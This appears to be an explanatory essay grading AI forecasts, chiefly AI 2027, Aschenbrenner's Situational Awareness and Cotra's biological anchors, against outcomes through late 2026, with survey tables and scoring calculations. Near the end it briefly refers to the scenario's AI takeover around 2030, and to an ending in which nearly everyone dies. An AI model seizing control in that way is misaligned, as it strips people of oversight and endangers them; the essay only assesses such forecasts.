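Lifland and colleagues made their largest error about the public. They had expected many more people to name AI as an important issue in one opinion survey, but the survey showed no increase. They wondered whether they had picked a bad measure, since AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier. A commenter replied that the team mostly hears from people who care about AI, and that the wider public had largely ignored or dismissed the attack on Hugging Face.

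In AI 2027, China's leader also pools the country's AI research and computing power in mid-2026. The team thinks it would probably have heard by now if this had happened, and Nardo notes that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another. The story was more accurate about China's technical position, putting Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones. In August the team estimated the gap at about four months, although it suspected the real gap was larger.

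Outside graders have reached broadly similar results. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), written by someone who works on AI in Hamburg, follows 53 predictions. In April it listed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track and 4 as behind. Another 13 were only starting to emerge, and 9 weren't yet testable. The first three groups make up 51 percent of all the predictions, or 87 percent if the emerging and untestable ones are left out. The tracker isn't fully independent, since it checks its grades against the AI Futures Project's own.

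According to the tracker, dangers were appearing before the capabilities that were supposed to produce them. By April, most of the capability predictions were behind schedule, but Anthropic had already reported that Claude Mythos Preview could find thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities by itself. The tracker matched this to an ability that Agent-2 has in early 2027.

In December, MIT Technology Review published its own check of the scenario. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Finds "AI 2027" Forecast Broadly on Track for Capabilities* (2026) reports that the magazine found the scenario largely right about AI companies' revenue, electricity use, datacentre spending, and hacking and coding ability, but wrong about several events in society. The stock market hadn't risen 30 percent, and no crowd of 10,000 had protested against AI in Washington. The magazine also cited a tracker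 by the consultant Johannes Haus, who divides the scenario into 66 hypotheses. Until a few weeks earlier, he had estimated progress at about 70 percent of the scenario's pace. His tracker may be a later version of the one from April, in which case it isn't separate confirmation.

AI 2027's revenue forecast for 2026 was too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that the leading company in the story has annualised revenue of $38 billion in September, when Anthropic had around $65 billion. Newsroom America reports a much smaller gap, with Anthropic close to the story's $35 billion by October, but it may have counted revenue received so far that year.

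### Surveys and superforecasters

The AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast 2025. Most were early in their careers, knew the field and expected fast progress, and half thought machines would beat people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

| Question | Level when people answered | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
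|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 = expert level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
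| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on most benchmarks but badly on revenue and public concern. Many assumed revenue would double or triple in a year, as it had before, but it grew 4.8-fold. They also started from an outdated figure.

Two of these questions are close to predictions in AI 2027, allowing a rough comparison of the two methods. Both forecasts were too high on SWE-bench, the survey by 7 points and the scenario by 10.5. Both were too low on revenue, the survey by 47 percent for three companies combined and the scenario by 10 percent for OpenAI alone. Each method therefore did better on one question. AI 2027 had a slight advantage because it was published in April 2025, when several more months of information were available. Both methods also overestimated how much the public would worry about AI.

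The survey asked for probabilities as well, which graders can score in a way that they can't score a plain story. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the result, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk level in several areas during 2025. The median forecasts were 60 percent for hacking, 30 percent for biological and similar weapons, and 65 percent for acting autonomously. OpenAI's models reached the higher level in all three, so the score is

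$$\frac{(1-0.60)^2+(1-0.30)^2+(1-0.65)^2}{3}\approx 0.26$$

which is slightly worse than guessing. Three questions are too few to judge anyone by, but the calculation shows where the forecasters lost most of their points. They hadn't expected AI to give non-experts much help with biological weapons.

Superforecasters, who are best known for predicting political events, did worse on AI. Todd compared forecasts from the LEAP panel, which includes experts, superforecasters and members of the public, with what happened by October 2026. All three groups underestimated progress, experts the least. Most people on the panel expected the 80 percent time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but their revenue had passed that by July.

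Heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. Todd estimates that when they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to eighteen months.

He was one of the forecasters himself and admits his mistakes. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030, but it reached 94 percent by September 2026. He had often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the faster one since 2024, because he didn't know whether the faster progress would continue. He had also treated gains in test scores as roughly constant in points. He now thinks a rise from 2 to 4 percent is equivalent to a rise from 10 to 20, not from 10 to 12.

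Forecasters did worst on mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few to predict it, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

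Even sceptical forecasts for a single year have failed. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) checked ten predictions in August. One was that AI without special training wouldn't be able to play a Pokémon game as well as a typical ten-year-old during 2026. In June, Claude Fable finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours.

But some cautious forecasts were right. Most of the panel expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now, and there haven't been any. In his 2021 essay, Kokotajlo also expected AI to have no visible effect on growth in 2026.

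The panel's results aren't a clean test of step-by-step reasoning. Superforecasters often break questions into parts, but we don't know how many did so here, and some may have known less about AI. Lee reports that in June 2026, despite its recent errors, the panel still gave a median date of 2050 for AGI. The definition was demanding, since AI would have to beat the top tenth of experts at 90 percent of non-physical work for no more than five times the cost of a person.

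### What happened to biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model also gave a median of 2050, for transformative AI. It is too early to judge that date, but one of the model's main inputs has proved wrong. Cotra was close on how much AI companies would spend and how much computing power each dollar would buy. But she assumed that algorithms would become about 30 percent more efficient a year, and the actual rate has been nearer 200 percent. Over five years, a 30 percent rate makes algorithms 3.7 times as efficient, while a 200 percent rate makes them 243 times as efficient.

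The error was large but easy to find and correct, because the model listed algorithmic progress separately. Modellers updated Tom Davidson's 2023 model in the same way, by replacing its inputs. A story that assumed slow algorithmic progress might have been just as wrong without containing any number to replace.

### A mixed case

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used both methods in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He extended trends in computing power and algorithms to project AGI by 2027, then described how the United States and China would respond.

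*How did Leo do* (March 2026) evaluates Aschenbrenner's predictions, with most of the analysis done by Claude. A reader responded with a live scorecard, which by mid-2026 listed three of his main predictions as on track: the growth of AI ability, the growth of computing power and algorithms, and the huge investment in datacentres. It listed one as wrong, that freely available models would fall far behind, because the best Chinese ones were only three to six months behind the leaders. His predictions of AGI by 2027 and a government-run AGI project were still open.

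The March evaluation called revenue his clearest miss. He had predicted annualised revenue of $100 billion by mid-2026, and the highest estimate at the time was $60 billion. But by July, according to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion. The prediction now looks accurate if it was about the industry, but wrong if it was about a single company. Either way, the evaluator graded it several months too early, while revenue was growing extremely fast.

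The trend lines in Aschenbrenner's essay have proved more accurate than its political forecasts, and the same is true of both of Kokotajlo's scenarios. Readers of *How did Leo do* disagreed about whether the race with China that Aschenbrenner described had begun. One saw no sign of it. Another thought that Chinese companies had become much more competitive, but that their government was treating AI chips as an ordinary industry and even delaying imports of better American ones.

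### Whether changing dates show learning

The AI Futures Project has changed its dates repeatedly since publishing AI 2027. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the median AGI dates of the project's two main forecasters, with AGI defined as AI that is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row of the table is approximate and comes from the team's April 2026 statement that both medians had moved earlier by about a year and a half.

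| When they made the forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues changed their forecast dates again. They all expected AI to make human AI researchers obsolete in 2027, and gave a 35 to 65 percent chance of AGI before 2028, assuming nobody deliberately slows progress.

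Several newspapers overstated how much the team's forecast changed in 2025. When the team published its new model that December, the newspapers compared its median dates with 2027, which had been the team's most likely year, not its median. Kokotajlo's median had moved by almost three years, from 2028 to the end of 2030. This mistake is easy to make with a scenario because it depicts only the most likely path.

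Changing one's mind isn't a fault if the evidence changes. If a forecaster's probabilities are consistent, they should expect to revise them, but they shouldn't be able to predict in which direction. There is also a rule for how much movement to expect. For a yes-or-no question that starts at probability $p$, the squared revisions up to the final answer should add up, on average, to

$$p(1-p)$$

Suppose Kokotajlo's probability of AGI before 2029 was 50 percent in April 2025, then moved to 30, 42, 50, and finally 80 percent in November 2026. These numbers are invented but roughly fit his medians. The squared changes add up to 0.15. A consistent forecaster who starts at 50 percent should expect a total of 0.25 by the time the question is settled, so swings of this size are normal.

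In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their dates earlier, mainly because METR's time horizons were growing faster and coding agents had become much more useful. This was an ordinary update on new evidence. Their move to later dates in 2025 was partly a response to slower progress, but they had also found mistakes in their first model.

Lifland's past forecasts suggest that he adjusted too slowly. Between 2021 and April 2025 he revised his median five times, each time to an earlier date. A forecaster who keeps revising in the same direction is probably giving new evidence too little weight. Lifland recalls that in 2021 he discounted short timelines because he thought people who worked on AI were biased towards them.

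The November change casts the most doubt on the models. In August, Lifland and colleagues had become slightly more confident because three ways of forecasting automated coding, based on time horizons, revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers, gave similar dates. This agreement was weaker evidence than it looked, because the same people had chosen the inputs for all three and admitted that they might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. Less than three months later, they estimated that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the team's, the August forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

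A surprise like this should reduce anyone's trust in the model. Suppose someone was 90 percent sure the model was sound, and thought a speed-up of this size had a 30 percent chance if the model was unsound. After seeing the speed-up, they should be only about 55 percent sure. The team has started looking for what went wrong but has reached no strong conclusions.

According to Lifland and colleagues, the speed-up puts reality about five months ahead of AI 2027 on this measure, which had been the scenario's weakest prediction nine months earlier. It isn't clear how much of the turnaround is real, since METR wouldn't be surprised by an overall acceleration at Anthropic of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. But if AI does take over AI research in 2027, the original scenario will have been more accurate than the improved model that replaced its forecasts. The scenario would deserve some credit for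 this, although it relied on calculations that its authors later found faulty.

Other forecasters moved in the same directions. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) reports that many experts had longer timelines at the end of 2025 than a year before, then shortened them within months. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and praised them as "alien tools" two months later. FutureSearch's median date for a superhuman coder moved only from 2032 in April 2025 to 2031 a year later. This steadiness looked like good judgement during 2025, as the AI 2027 forecasters moved towards FutureSearch's date, but it will look like a failure to learn if superhuman coders arrive in 2027.

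### What the scores can't separate

These results are hard to credit to either method because the same people use both. Cotra built the best-known long-range model and came third in the AI Digest's survey, and Kokotajlo told Collier that he had extrapolated from her work when he wrote his 2021 story. AI 2027 took its time horizons from a model, so when that prediction comes true, it is a success for the model at least as much as for the story. AI 2027 had no model to draw on for Chinese politics, and its predictions there were wrong.

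Famous forecasts also aren't a fair sample. If 50 people each publish a scenario with a 5 percent chance of looking impressive five years later, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one will, and people will remember that one. This probably matters less for Kokotajlo than for most successful forecasters, since very few people were writing detailed AI scenarios in 2021. AI 2027 avoids the problem because it became famous before anyone could know whether it was right.

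Success so far is also weak evidence about the longer-term questions. In the AI Digest's survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans by 2030 predicted the next year's test scores about as well as people who expected it later, so the results didn't show which group was right about AGI. Kokotajlo told Collier that the success of his first essay should raise people's trust in AI 2027 by an amount that is "certainly not zero, but not infinite". The essay covered the steps from chatbots to agents, whereas AI 2027 goes on to new kinds of AI and an intelligence explosion.

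No prediction of an AI takeover has reached its deadline. Carlsmith's is 2070, and the takeover in AI 2027 happens around 2030. The scenario's two endings are identical until October 2027, so even if all its predictions up to that month were correct, they would equally support the ending in which nearly everyone dies and the one in which people keep control.

Later stages may also be harder to grade, because most of the decisive events in AI 2027 happen in secret inside one company. Newsroom America reports that MIT Technology Review has warned that AI companies could begin to keep their best models for their own research. If they do, outsiders may not be able to repeat this kind of check.
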